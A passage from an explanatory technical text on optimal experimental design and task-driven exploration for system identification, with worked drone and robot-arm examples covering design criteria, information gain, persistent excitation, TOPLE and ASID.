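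With several parameters, $F$ becomes a matrix. It is simplest for a linear model, $y=f(x)^\top\theta+\text{noise}$, where $x$ is the setting of the experiment and $f(x)$ lists the known quantities that multiply the parameters. If the noise is independent with variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$F=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)f(x_i)^\top,\qquad \operatorname{Cov}(\hat\theta)=F^{-1},\qquad \operatorname{Var}\big(\hat y(x)\big)=f(x)^\top F^{-1}f(x).$$

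Here $\hat\theta$ is the least-squares estimate and $\hat y(x)$ is the predicted average response at $x$. Neither $\theta$ nor the measured values appear on the right-hand sides, so engineers can calculate the precision of every estimate and prediction before taking any measurements. This requires setting $x$ directly, whereas in a moving system they have to steer the system towards it.

### Choosing a criterion

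Engineers have to reduce the matrix to a single number to rank designs. *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) traces the lettered names for the usual ways of doing this to Kiefer's work in 1958.

| Criterion | What the best design minimises | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | Average variance of the parameter estimates | How accurate is a typical parameter? |
| D | Volume of the joint confidence region | How large is the set of plausible parameter values? |
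| E | Largest eigenvalue of $F^{-1}$ | How uncertain is the worst-determined combination of parameters? |
| G | Largest prediction variance in a region | How uncertain is the worst prediction? |
| V or I | Average prediction variance over chosen states | How uncertain are predictions where the policy will go? |
| c | Variance of one combination of parameters | How uncertain is one particular prediction? |

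Changing a parameter's units, for example from metres to centimetres, can change which design is best under the A and E criteria, but not under the D criterion. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that a D-optimal design is G-optimal over the region where the measurements are taken, provided the design can assign any fraction of the measurements to each point.

But the A, D and E criteria also count information about parameters that may not affect the candidate policy. Suppose a drone has ten coefficients, each with its own bench test, and only one affects its behaviour in gusts. Engineers following the D criterion would split the tests equally, and their estimate of that coefficient would have ten times the variance it would have if they had used all the tests on it.

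The V criterion avoids this if the engineers average over the policy's own visitation distribution $d^\pi$:

$$\sum_x d^\pi(x)\, f(x)^\top F^{-1} f(x)=\operatorname{tr}(F^{-1}M),\qquad M=\sum_x d^\pi(x) f(x)f(x)^\top.$$

This is the epistemic part of the squared prediction error in the states the policy visits. Definitions of the criterion differ. *Optimal subsampling designs* (2023) allows any weighting of states, whereas *Extensions of the regret-minimization algorithm for optimal design* (2025) averages over the points available for measurement, which could all be in calm air. Engineers who use ready-made software should check which average it computes. *Ascent with Quadratic Assistance for the Construction of Exact Experimental Designs* (2018) shows how to convert the problem for a chosen region into an A-optimal one, so engineers can also use algorithms written for A-optimality.

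If the engineers want to predict crash risk, the c criterion is more direct. They calculate how much the predicted risk changes when each parameter changes slightly, and use those sensitivities as the combination $c$. The variance of the predicted risk is then approximately $c^\top F^{-1}c$. This approximation is good only when the remaining uncertainty is small enough for the risk to vary almost linearly with the parameters.

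### A straight line measured from a distance

Suppose engineers can measure the force on a drone in winds of 0 to 6 m/s, and the candidate policy will face 12 m/s. If we rescale wind speed so that the measured range runs from $-1$ to 1, the target is at $x=3$. The model is a straight line with noise of variance 1:

$$y=\theta_0+\theta_1x+\varepsilon.$$

Let $\bar x$ be the average of the $n$ measurement points and $s^2$ their average squared distance from $\bar x$. With $f(x)=(1,x)^\top$, the general formula gives

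$$\operatorname{Var}\big(\hat y(x)\big)=\frac{1}{n}\left(1+\frac{(x-\bar x)^2}{s^2}\right).$$

The 1 comes from uncertainty about the line's height at the centre of the data. The other term comes from uncertainty about its slope, which matters more with distance from the centre.

- If the points are evenly spread, $\bar x=0$ and $s^2=1/3$, so the variance at $x=3$ is $(1+27)/n=28/n$.
- If half the points are at each end, $s^2=1$ and the variance is $(1+9)/n=10/n$.

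The engineers can do slightly better with an unequal split. A line's value at 3 is twice its value at $+1$ minus its value at $-1$. With a share $w$ of the measurements at $+1$, the variance of that prediction is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{4}{w}+\frac{1}{1-w}\right),$$

which is smallest at $w=2/3$, where it equals $(6+3)/n=9/n$. The upper end gets more of the measurements because errors there count double.

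No design within the range can achieve a lower variance. Bos, Levenberg and Ortega-Cerdà (2019), in *Optimal Polynomial Prediction Measures and Extremal Polynomial Growth*, credit the solution for polynomials to Hoel and Levine and explain the 9. Among all lines that stay between $-1$ and 1 in the measured range, the one that grows fastest reaches 3 at the target, and the smallest possible variance is $3^2/n = 9/n$. The extra variance from not measuring at the target therefore depends on how much a model can change there while hardly changing within the measured range. Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1965), in *On a Theorem of Hoel and Levine on Extrapolation Designs*, extended the result to some models that are not polynomials.

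Measuring at $x=3$ itself gives a variance of $1/n$, because the engineers can average the readings. They learn nothing about the slope this way, but they don't need it. This design is worthless by the D criterion, because it can't separate the two parameters.

| Where the engineers measure | Variance at 12 m/s | Measurements for a standard deviation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly from 0 to 6 m/s | $28/n$ | 2,800 |
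| Half at 0, half at 6 m/s | $10/n$ | 1,000 |
| One third at 0, two thirds at 6 m/s | $9/n$ | 900 |
| At 12 m/s | $1/n$ | 100 |

Good experimental design reduces the number of measurements from 2,800 to 900, but one measurement at 12 m/s still replaces nine at lower speeds. If the linear model is correct, measuring only at lower speeds is worthwhile only when the combined expense and risk to the drone and people of a measurement at 12 m/s is more than nine times that of one at a lower speed. For a target at distance $x$ on the rescaled axis, one measurement at the target replaces $x^2$ measurements at lower speeds, which is 2.25 for a target at 7.5 m/s and 25 for one at 18 m/s.

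If the engineers can extend the safe range from 6 to 9 m/s, halfway to the target, the best variance at 12 m/s falls from $9/n$ to about $2.8/n$. This removes more than three quarters of the variance added by extrapolating. If they don't know exactly how strong the wind will be, they can design the experiment for the strongest wind they expect. *Some overview on unbiased interpolation and extrapolation designs* (2014) proves that the best design for a distant point also minimises the largest variance anywhere between the edge of the measured range and that point.

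The average criterion would be a poor guide here. If the drone spends 99% of its time at 3 m/s and 1% at 12 m/s, splitting the measurements equally between the two ends gives an average variance of only $1.09/n$, but the variance at 12 m/s is $10/n$. For a safety guarantee, the engineers should limit the worst variance in the states that matter, or weight each state by the consequences of an error there. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) likewise recommends the G criterion when predictions matter over a whole region.

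These figures assume that the line stays straight up to 12 m/s. If it may curve, staying away from that speed reduces accuracy much more. Evenly spread points also become more attractive, because they minimise the worst-case bias, as *Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias* (2025) proves.

### Expected information gain

The Bayesian counterpart begins with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the parameters that expresses what the engineers believe before the experiment. After a measurement $y$, Bayes' rule turns it into a *posterior*. In 1956, Lindley proposed measuring an experiment by how much it reduces uncertainty on average, with uncertainty expressed as Shannon entropy $H$:

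$$\text{EIG}(\xi)=\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[H\big(p(\theta)\big)-H\big(p(\theta|y,\xi)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\xi$ is the design, and EIG stands for *expected information gain*. The average is over the results possible under the model and the prior. For a single quantity with a normal distribution, a gain of one bit halves the standard deviation.

For a linear model with normal noise and a normal prior, maximising EIG is equivalent to minimising the determinant of the posterior covariance, the Bayesian version of the D criterion. The software package *cvxoptdes* (2026) uses this equivalence to choose new measurements that best supplement existing information.

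The EIG about parameters can also favour the wrong experiment. In the wind example, suppose the engineers' priors for $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ are both normal with variance 1, and they can take 90 measurements. Taking half at each end of the safe range yields 6.5 bits about the parameters, while taking them all at 12 m/s yields 4.9. But the first design yields only 3.3 bits about the prediction at 12 m/s, leaving it with a standard deviation of 0.33, while the second yields 4.9 bits and leaves a standard deviation of 0.11.

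Engineers can avoid this by calculating the information gain about the prediction itself. Huan and colleagues give an example in which one sensor measures a substance spreading and drifting from an unknown source. The best sensor position for locating the source is quite different from the best position for predicting the later concentration at a given spot. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, report a recent argument that machine-learning researchers should choose training data to maximise information about predictions instead of model parameters. *Certified Bayesian optimal experimental design* (2026) studies designs that are informative about a quantity of interest when other unknowns also affect the measurements.

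*Transductive Active Learning* (Hübotter, Treven and colleagues, 2024) examines the case that matters most before deployment, where experimenters want predictions outside the region they can sample. It proves that, under regularity assumptions, repeatedly choosing the sample expected to most reduce uncertainty about the targets brings that uncertainty down to the smallest level obtainable from the accessible data. That level can be above zero. For example, if the forces in a steady wind and in a gust have a joint normal prior with a correlation of 0.8, knowing the steady-wind force exactly would still leave 36% of the variance in the gust force. In the straight-line example, more data can always reduce the uncertainty, but only because a line has so few ways to vary.

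Outside simple models, calculating EIG takes a lot of computation. Each simulated result requires finding that result's probability averaged over all parameter values, which usually takes another simulation. Rainforth and colleagues explain that the mean squared error of this *nested Monte Carlo* method shrinks at best in proportion to $C^{-2/3}$, where $C$ is the amount of computation. Making the typical error ten times smaller therefore takes 1,000 times as much computation, compared with 100 times for an ordinary simulated average.

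Newer methods reduce the cost in several ways. Multilevel Monte Carlo combines cheap and expensive estimates so that their biases cancel, and recovers the ordinary rate. *Variational* methods train a model $q(\theta|y,\xi)$ to approximate the posterior and use it to compute a lower bound:

$$\text{EIG}(\xi)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(\theta|y,\xi)-\log p(\theta)\big].$$

A computer can improve $q$ and the design at the same time by following gradients. Other approximations give upper bounds. Engineers should compute both upper and lower bounds, because if the bounds are loose, a design with a higher lower bound may not be better. *Deep adaptive design* trains a neural network on simulated experiments before the real ones begin. The network then uses the results so far to pick each new setting almost instantly, and its training takes later experiments into account. *Efficient Bayesian Optimal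 Experimental Design for Expensive Computational Models* (2026) addresses problems where the model takes a lot of computation to run and the list of possible designs is finite.

### When the best design depends on the unknown parameters

In a nonlinear model, the Fisher information usually varies with the parameters. Suppose a gust pushes a drone 1 m off its path, and after $t$ seconds the remaining deviation is $e^{-\theta t}$ metres. The engineers want to learn the recovery rate $\theta$ and can take one reading per gust, with noise variance $\sigma^2$. The information is

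$$F(\theta)=\frac{t^2e^{-2\theta t}}{\sigma^2}.$$

At $t=0$ the deviation is 1 m whatever $\theta$ is, and after a long wait it is nearly zero for any $\theta$, so neither reading helps to estimate $\theta$. The best time to measure is $t=1/\theta$, but the engineers can't calculate it without knowing $\theta$.

The simplest response is to plan for a best guess. Chernoff (1953), in *Locally Optimal Designs for Estimating Parameters*, showed that if engineers want to estimate just one of $k$ unknown parameters and the total number of experiments is large, such a design needs at most $k$ different experiments, repeated in the right proportions. But the design can be poor if the guess is wrong. The table shows how many times more readings the engineers would need than if they had known the true rate.

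| When they take the readings | $\theta=0.5$ | $\theta=1$ | $\theta=2$ | $\theta=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s (best guess $\theta=1$) | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 25 |
| 0.25 s (worst case) | 11 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.53 s (averaged over the four rates) | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Half at 0.25 s, half at 1 s | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

A *sequential* approach starts from the guess, takes some readings, updates the estimate and designs the next experiment for the new value. If the true rate is 4, the first readings at 1 s will average about 0.02 m instead of the expected 0.37 m. If the noise is small, these readings show that the rate is well above 1, though not its precise value, so the next readings should come earlier. *Specimen design for material parameter identification using topology optimization* (2026) describes the same cycle for choosing the shape of a test piece to measure a material's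 properties. The drawback, as Rainforth and colleagues point out, is that each round treats the current estimate as true and ignores its uncertainty.

A *robust* approach chooses the design with the best worst-case result over all plausible parameters. Here the hardest rate to estimate is 4, so the engineers would take every reading at 0.25 s. This protects them if the rate is 4, but if it is 0.5, they need 11 times as many readings as they would at the best time for that rate. Huan and colleagues also note that the calculation is usually difficult. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) applies worst-case reasoning to Bayesian design.

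A *Bayesian* approach averages over a prior. The 0.53 s in the table maximises the average logarithm of the information when all four rates are equally likely. Some statisticians call this pseudo-Bayesian because it uses the prior to choose the design but doesn't use the posterior to evaluate it. EIG uses both the prior and the posterior. Engineers can combine the Bayesian approach with the sequential one by using the posterior from each experiment as the prior for the next, while still accounting for their uncertainty.

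For most test programmes that combination seems best, since later rounds can correct a poor first design. The robust approach is better when the team can run only one dangerous test, or has to promise a given precision for every plausible parameter value. Even then, the team may lose little by dividing the readings between two times, as the last row of the table shows.

None of these approaches corrects a wrong equation. If the drone swings back and forth as it returns to its path, readings at a single time can still yield a precise value of $\theta$ without revealing the swing. Rainforth and colleagues warn that Bayesian design, especially when adaptive, can fail seriously if the model is misspecified, and that simpler rules of thumb may work better when engineers cannot build an accurate model.

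## Choosing inputs that drive a system into informative states

The designs so far assume that engineers can take a measurement at any setting they like. With a flying drone, they choose only the motor commands, and the dynamics determine which states follow. To measure drag at 10 m/s, they have to accelerate the drone for several seconds, and if the drag is unexpectedly high, it may never reach that speed. So even with a linear model, engineers can't calculate beforehand exactly how precise an experiment will be, because that depends on the states the drone visits, which depend on the unknown parameters.

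### Inputs that leave a parameter undetermined

Let $x_t$ be a drone's sideways distance from its path and $u_t$ the correcting command, with

$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+b\,u_t+w_t,$$

where $w_t$ is random noise from turbulence. Suppose all the logs come from a controller that sets $u_t=-0.8x_t$. Then $x_{t+1}=(a-0.8b)x_t+w_t$, so the logs reveal only the value of $a-0.8b$. If it is 0.5, the drone could have $a=0.9$ and $b=0.5$, or $a=1.3$ and $b=1$, and another year of the same logs would not settle which. The difference matters if the motors miss their commands for half a second, or 25 steps. With $a=0.9$, a deviation of 1 cm would shrink to less than 1 mm. With $a=1.3$, it would grow to 7 m.

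These logs lack *persistent excitation*. Write $z_t=(x_t,u_t)$. The inputs are persistently exciting if, for some window length $N$ and some $\lambda>0$,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=s+1}^{s+N} z_t z_t^\top \succeq \lambda I\quad\text{for every } s.$$

This means that in every window of $N$ steps, the average squared component of the data in every direction is at least $\lambda$. Under the old controller, all the points lie on the line $u=-0.8x$, so the data have no component perpendicular to that line and $\lambda$ can only be zero.

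Engineers can fix this by adding a small random command, with variance $q$, to the controller's own. Let $k$ be the old gain of $-0.8$, $s^2$ the variance of $x_t$ and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. Under a new gain $k'$, the drone would keep a fraction $a+bk'$ of any deviation from one step to the next. After $T$ steps, the variance of the least-squares estimate of that fraction is about

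$$\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{s^2}+\frac{(k'-k)^2}{q}\right).$$

The second term is the extra uncertainty from changing the policy. With $\sigma^2=1$ and $q=0.01$, after 10,000 steps of flight a team can estimate the response under the old gain with a standard deviation of 0.009, but the standard deviation for the response with no controller is 0.08. The more the candidate policy differs from the one in the logs, the more excitation the team needs to add.

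The type of signal also affects which parameters can be identified. Without noise, a constant command $u$ makes the drone settle at $bu/(1-a)$, which reveals only the ratio $b/(1-a)$. The response to a sine wave has both an amplitude and a delay, which are enough to determine $a$ and $b$.

Some parameters can't be determined with any choice of input. A parameter is *structurally identifiable* if perfect, noise-free data from suitable inputs would determine it uniquely. Suppose a drone's upward acceleration is $(c/m)u-g$, where $m$ is its mass, $c$ the strength of its motors and $g$ gravity. Engineers can estimate $c/m$ from motion data, but not $c$ and $m$ separately, however the drone flies. If they add a known payload of 0.5 kg and the ratio falls from 10 to 8, they can work out that $m$ is 2 kg. They don't need to know $m$ separately if the candidate policy always flies without a payload,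 because only the ratio affects its flight. Engineers can check structural identifiability from the equations before any flight to find out whether they need to change the inputs or the experiment itself.

### What parameter errors cost

How much excitation a team needs, and in which directions, depends on the task. Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2021), in *Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems*, work this out for systems of the form

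$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t,$$

where $x_t$ and $u_t$ are now lists of numbers and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate. The experimenters know this form but not the matrices $A$ and $B$, which together make up the unknown $\theta$. They run the system once for $T$ steps with a limited budget of input power:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert u_t\rVert^2\le T\gamma^2.$$

They then fit an estimate $\hat\theta$ by least squares and choose the controller that would be best if $\hat\theta$ were exact, a rule called *certainty equivalence*. They judge this controller by its *excess cost*, the difference between its real cost and the lowest possible cost, ignoring costs during the experiment. The main example is the *linear-quadratic regulator*, a controller that minimises the long-run average of a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared inputs.

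The excess cost is zero when $\hat\theta=\theta$ and can't be negative, so for small errors it grows with their square:

$$\text{excess cost}\ \propto\ (\hat\theta-\theta)^\top H\,(\hat\theta-\theta).$$

The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the excess cost with respect to the estimated parameters. Its entries are large for parameters whose errors lead to a bad controller, and zero for parameters that make no difference. The other ingredient is the average covariance of the states and inputs that the experiment produces. With $z_t$ again standing for $x_t$ and $u_t$ stacked together, it is

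$$\Gamma=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big[z_t z_t^\top\big].$$

For each row of $A$ and $B$, the Fisher information is $T\Gamma/\sigma^2$, so the estimation errors have a covariance of about $\sigma^2\Gamma^{-1}/T$. Combining the two gives

$$\text{excess cost}\ \approx\ \text{constant}\times\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\operatorname{tr}(H\Gamma^{-1}),$$

with one copy of $\Gamma$ for each row. This has the same form as the V criterion, but $H$ replaces the average over the policy's states.

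Wagenmaker and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. If $\Gamma$ is the best the power budget allows, no exploration method or rule for turning the data into a controller can do better by more than a constant factor on every system close to the true one. But the constants are so large that, for five states and five inputs at 95% confidence, the main term of the proven upper bound is more than 300,000 times that of the lower bound. Engineers can therefore use $\operatorname{tr}(H\Gamma^{-1})$ to compare designs, but not to decide how long to fly.

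The method also works when the candidate policy is already fixed. The team then uses the data to predict the policy's crash risk rather than to choose a controller, and the loss is the squared error of that prediction. $H$ becomes a multiple of $cc^\top$, where $c$ is the vector of sensitivities from the c criterion, so minimising $\operatorname{tr}(H\Gamma^{-1})$ is equivalent to applying that criterion.

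### TOPLE, epoch by epoch

The best input minimises $\operatorname{tr}(H\Gamma^{-1})$, but both matrices depend on the unknown $\theta$. The algorithm in Wagenmaker and colleagues, called TOPLE (from "task-optimal experiment design"), therefore works in rounds, or *epochs*:

1. In the opening epoch, it sends random noise to the system, with the whole power budget spread evenly over the inputs, and fits a rough $\hat\theta$.
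2. It calculates $H$ for $\hat\theta$ and finds the periodic signal that would minimise $\operatorname{tr}(H\Gamma^{-1})$ if $\hat\theta$ were correct.
3. It plays this signal for twice as long as the previous epoch. The signal gets half the power budget and random noise gets the other half, so that the data still cover every direction if $\hat\theta$ is wrong.
4. It refits $\hat\theta$ to all the data so far and returns to step 2. When the time is up, it outputs the best controller for the latest estimate.

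If each epoch is twice as long as the one before and the first lasts 100 steps, ten epochs take 102,300 steps, of which the last takes 51,200. About half the data therefore come from the design based on the most data, so a poor early guess does little harm.

Periodic signals make step 2 manageable. A stable linear system responds to a sine wave with a sine wave of the same frequency, so each frequency contributes separately to $\Gamma$, and the algorithm only has to divide the power among frequencies and input directions. Wagenmaker and colleagues slightly enlarge the set of allowed divisions to make the problem convex, so gradient descent can find the best solution. They then show how to achieve any such solution by applying several ordinary signals one after another.

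The frequency of an input can greatly affect how much it moves the system. Suppose one coordinate keeps 99% of any deviation from each step to the next. Random input with an average power of 1 gives that coordinate a mean square of about 50, while a sine wave of the same power with a period of 628 steps gives it about 5,000. A constant input of the same power would give 10,000, but the state would then stay proportional to the input, so the data could not separate their effects.

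### Where other designs waste effort

Wagenmaker and colleagues compare TOPLE with three alternatives in two constructed examples. Two do not depend on the task. One minimises the average parameter error, like the A criterion, and the other minimises the error in the worst-determined direction, like the E criterion. The third is random noise whose power they tune to the task. In the "slow coordinate" example, one coordinate keeps a fraction $\rho$ of its deviation at each step and the others keep none. In the "costly coordinate" example, all coordinates keep the same fraction $\rho$, but deviations in one of them are penalised far more heavily.

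The table shows how the excess cost grows when $r=1/(1-\rho)$ is large, for a system with $m$ state coordinates and $m$ inputs. It leaves out constants and a common factor of $\sigma^2/(\gamma^2T)$.

| Design | Slow coordinate | Costly coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| TOPLE | $m^2r^2$ | $r^4$ |
| Lowest average parameter error | $m\,r^{5/2}$ | $m\,r^4$ |
| Lowest worst-direction error | $m\,r^3$ | $m\,r^4$ |
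| Tuned random noise | $r^3$ | $m^2r^4$ |

In the slow-coordinate example, both task-blind designs put most of their power into the other coordinates, because these are harder to move. But deviations build up in the slow coordinate, so errors about it hurt task performance the most. As $\rho$ approaches 1, TOPLE's advantage grows without limit.

In the costly-coordinate example, TOPLE outperforms the task-blind designs by a factor of $m$ and tuned noise by a factor of $m^2$. With 12 coordinates, these factors are 12 and 144. TOPLE's slow waves move the other coordinates so far that a little power is enough to learn how they affect the costly one, whereas noise needs a substantial share of its power for each of them.

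This example is extreme, though. The full advantage appears only when $r$ is much larger than $m^2$, and the proof gives the heavily penalized coordinate an extra weight of $r^4$. At $\rho=0.99$, a deviation in that coordinate is penalized about 100 million times as much as one elsewhere. Few real tasks weight one coordinate so heavily, so gains in practice are likely to be smaller.

Simulations of both examples agreed with the theory about how the excess cost grows with $\rho$ and $m$. Each run had 60,000 steps, equivalent to 20 minutes of flight at 50 steps a second. In a more ordinary test, Wagenmaker and colleagues linked five coordinates in a chain and chose the input effects and costs at random. TOPLE also beat the three alternatives there, on average over 225 runs. The alternatives had an advantage in all these comparisons because they used the true $A$ and $B$ to design their inputs,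 while TOPLE had to learn them. But every simulated system was exactly linear, so the tests don't show how TOPLE performs when the model has the wrong form.

### Why flying well produces poor data

An operator might prefer to let a drone learn during paid deliveries, and would then naturally aim for low *regret*, the total extra cost while learning compared with using the best controller from the start. The lowest achievable regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt T$. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that, on at least some systems close to the true one, a learner with regret $R$ ends up with a controller whose excess cost is at least of order $1/R$. With the lowest regret, the excess cost therefore falls no faster than $1/\sqrt T$, compared with $1/T$ for TOPLE. Cutting the excess cost to a tenth takes 100 times as much data for the low-regret learner and ten times as much for TOPLE.

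The cause is the same as in the drone logs. As the learner approaches the best gain $K$, its inputs approach $u=Kx$, and the data contain almost no information about how the system responds to inputs off that line. Under this controller, a system $(A-\Delta K,\,B+\Delta)$ behaves identically for every $\Delta$, although each version may have a different best controller. For example, if the cost is $x^2+0.57u^2$, the best gain is $-0.8$ for the drone with $a=0.9$ and $b=0.5$, but $-0.98$ for the drone with $a=1.3$ and $b=1$. Using $-0.8$ on the second drone raises the cost only about 6% above the minimum, so the operator might not mind. But the same ambiguity left the team unsure whether a half-second loss of commands would move the drone by less than a millimetre or by 7 m.

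### Data from a controller in the loop

Research on *identification for control*, which fits models to help design a good controller rather than to be accurate everywhere, suggests that experiments can work better with the controller left on. *For Model-based Control Design, Closed-loop Identification Gives Better Performance* (Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne, 1996) compared experiments with and without feedback. It assumed that the true system was one of the models under consideration, so that all the error came from noise. The best final controllers came from *closed-loop* data, collected with feedback on. An earlier conference paper, *Identification for control* (Hjalmarsson, Gevers and colleagues, 1994), reports this advantage for three design goals: minimum variance, a version of the linear-quadratic problem with noisy measurements, and making the system follow a chosen reference model.

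The one-dimensional drone helps explain why. Suppose the only goal is to keep $x^2$ small, with no penalty on the input. The best gain is $k^*=-a/b$, and small errors in $a$ and $b$ matter only through the estimate of $a+bk^*$. By the variance formula above, flying with the gain $k^*$ removes the extra uncertainty from changing the policy. The systems consistent with the data all have the same best gain, so not knowing which is the true one does no harm. If the goal also penalizes the input, these systems have different best gains, and the engineers need to deliberately vary the input.

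Both results therefore support keeping a controller in the loop, preferably one close to the controller the team will deploy, and adding a designed signal to its commands. The team does not know the best controller at the start, so it has to alternate between experiments and redesign. If the candidate policy is fixed, the team can fly it with a designed signal added, provided this is safe. The data then come from roughly the states the system will visit in deployment, which also helps if the model is too simple to be accurate everywhere.

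TOPLE's input signals don't react to the state within an epoch. Wagenmaker and colleagues show that such signals are within a constant factor of optimal when the budget limits only input power. They note that the best experiment may need feedback if the budget also limits how far the system moves.

### What the power budget does not limit

A power budget does not ensure safety, because TOPLE often gains information by moving the system a long way with little input. With the 628-step wave, the system's state would typically be about 70 times as large as the input. If the input is a push that displaces a drone by 5 cm in one step, the drone could swing several metres.

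Wagenmaker and colleagues suggest a budget that also penalises squared deviations, but they only outline how to solve the resulting problem, and the budget would still limit an average. Suppose a drone is allowed a root-mean-square deviation of 33 cm and its deviations follow a normal distribution. It would be more than 1 m off its path in about 0.3% of steps, or around eight steps a minute. If there is a wall 1 m away, the team needs to limit the deviation at every step.

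The guarantee also requires a stable system, one in which deviations die out without feedback. A drone's position does not return on its own after a push, so the theorem doesn't cover a drone without a controller. The team could restart the system repeatedly, or keep a stabilising controller running and apply the power budget only to the added signal. Wagenmaker and colleagues propose both but leave the proofs to future work.

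They also require the cost to vary smoothly with the controller and its parameters. A crash happens at a sharp boundary, although random gusts can make its probability smooth. The linear form must be correct too. If drag rises with the square of speed, TOPLE can fit the wrong equation even when it chooses its inputs very efficiently.

### Nonlinear systems

In linear systems, random noise usually reaches every direction of the state space eventually, though it may do so inefficiently. A nonlinear system can have effects that appear only in states that noise practically never reaches. For example, a drone near the ground gets extra lift from the air it pushes down, and random commands at a height of 20 m would reveal nothing about this effect.

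Wagenmaker, Shi and Jamieson (2023), in *Optimal Exploration for Model-Based RL in Nonlinear Systems*, extend the method to

$$x_{t+1}=A\,\phi(x_t,u_t)+w_t,$$

where $\phi$ is a known list of nonlinear functions, called features, and $A$ is unknown. Their opening example has one state coordinate and ten narrow bumps in the dynamics, each of which affects the motion only within 0.1 of its centre. The goal is to hold the state at the centre of one bump, so the other nine don't matter. Random inputs almost never reached the right bump. A method that tried to learn all the parameters equally well spent time on all ten. Neither found a good controller in the time available, whereas the task-driven method found one that was nearly optimal.

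The method again uses epochs and $\operatorname{tr}(H\Gamma^{-1})$, but it can no longer solve for the best signal frequency by frequency. Instead, it turns experiment design into a series of ordinary control problems. It calculates how much each state and input would reduce $\operatorname{tr}(H\Gamma^{-1})$, given the data so far, and treats that reduction as a reward. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then looks for a policy that maximizes this reward on the real system. The method adds the new data, recalculates the rewards and repeats.

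The upper and lower bounds on the excess cost have the same main term as in the linear case. In simulations of a simplified drone and a car, the method needed about half as many episodes as random or uniform exploration. For the drone, it reduced the excess cost to 10 in fewer than 20 episodes of 50 steps, while the others took more than 40. But this drone was essentially a point mass under gravity, without aerodynamics, so the test provides little evidence about performance in gusts. The exact algorithm may also require too much computation, and in their simulations Wagenmaker and colleagues used approximations that the proof doesn't fully cover.

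Someone also has to supply the features, which can come from physics or from a network trained on earlier data, as in O'Connell and colleagues' drone controller. If none of the features can represent a sudden gust, $H$ has no entry for gusts and the method won't choose inputs to learn about them. A large set of random features can approximate any sufficiently smooth system, but the error shrinks only with the square root of their number, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many features.

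*FLEX* (Blanke and Lelarge, 2023) reduces the computation by choosing each input to maximise the information from the next step alone. It works with many kinds of parametric model, including in systems that change over time, and it performed competitively with other leading methods on later control tasks. Looking only one step ahead is a drawback in the example with ten bumps, because the first steps towards a distant bump reveal nothing about it. The other 2023 method plans further ahead, but it has to learn how to reach informative states by trying policies on the real system, and some of those trials may be dangerous. Engineers can avoid many of these trials by planning the exploration in a simulator first, as the robotics method ASID does.

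## Using simulators and learned models to plan the exploration

Memmel, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *ASID*, use a rough simulator to design an experiment that a robot arm performs only once on the real object. The simulator has the right equations but the wrong values for a few parameters $\theta$, such as an object's mass or friction. The method has five steps:

1. In simulation, train an exploration policy whose motions reveal as much as possible about $\theta$.
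2. Run this policy once on the real robot and record what happens.
3. Replay the recorded actions in the simulator, adjusting $\theta$ until the simulated motion matches the real one.
4. Train a task policy in the corrected simulator.
5. Run the task policy on the real robot without further training.

In step 1, they assume that the next state is $f_\theta(s,a)$ plus normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The Fisher information from a policy $\pi$ is then

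$$F(\theta,\pi)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta f_\theta(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta(s_t,a_t)^\top\Big].$$

Pushing an object provides information about its mass, because the next state depends on the mass, while moving the arm through the air beside it provides none. The exploration policy minimises $\operatorname{tr}(F^{-1})$, the A criterion. Since the true $\theta$ is unknown, Memmel and colleagues average this quantity over a range of plausible values.

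### Why exploration transfers when the task policy fails

Memmel and colleagues give the example of an arm that has to hit a ball of unknown mass to a target. A task policy trained with the wrong mass will hit the ball too hard or too softly. To learn the mass, though, the arm only has to touch the ball, and an error in the simulated mass cannot stop the arm from reaching it, because the mass has no effect on the arm until they touch.

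Exploration can also tolerate many failed attempts. Suppose an exploration policy and a task policy each succeed 90% of the time in simulation, but the simulator's errors lower both rates to 30% in reality. Ten exploratory runs would still have a 97% chance of producing at least one useful contact, but few operators would deploy a task policy that succeeds 30% of the time.

*Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this argument. The simulator need not match reality under any parameter values, but its next-state probabilities must never differ too much from the real ones. Some policy must also be able to reach every relevant kind of state in the simulator. Under these and some structural assumptions, a learner that transfers a set of exploration policies needs a number of real samples that is only polynomial in the size of the problem. A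 learner that transfers the task policy directly can need exponentially more, as can one that explores only by randomly changing its current best actions. In a puck-pushing task on a real robot arm, transferring exploration policies succeeded in all six trials, while direct transfer succeeded in none.

A drone in gusts is a harder case. The wind acts on it throughout the exploratory flight, so a wrong estimate of the wind affects where the drone goes. A failed attempt can also destroy the drone, whereas a robot arm that misses a ball can try again.

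### ASID on a real arm

Memmel and colleagues tested ASID on two tasks. In the first, the arm handled a rod with an unknown weight distribution and then had to balance it on a ledge. ASID succeeded in 6 of 9 attempts, while a policy trained in simulators with randomised parameters, without any real exploration, failed all 9. In the second, the arm had to shoot a puck along a waxed board into a target zone. ASID succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts and the randomised-simulator policy in 3 of 10. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one for the rod would appear by chance in less than 1% of such experiments, and one at least as large as that for the puck in about 18%.

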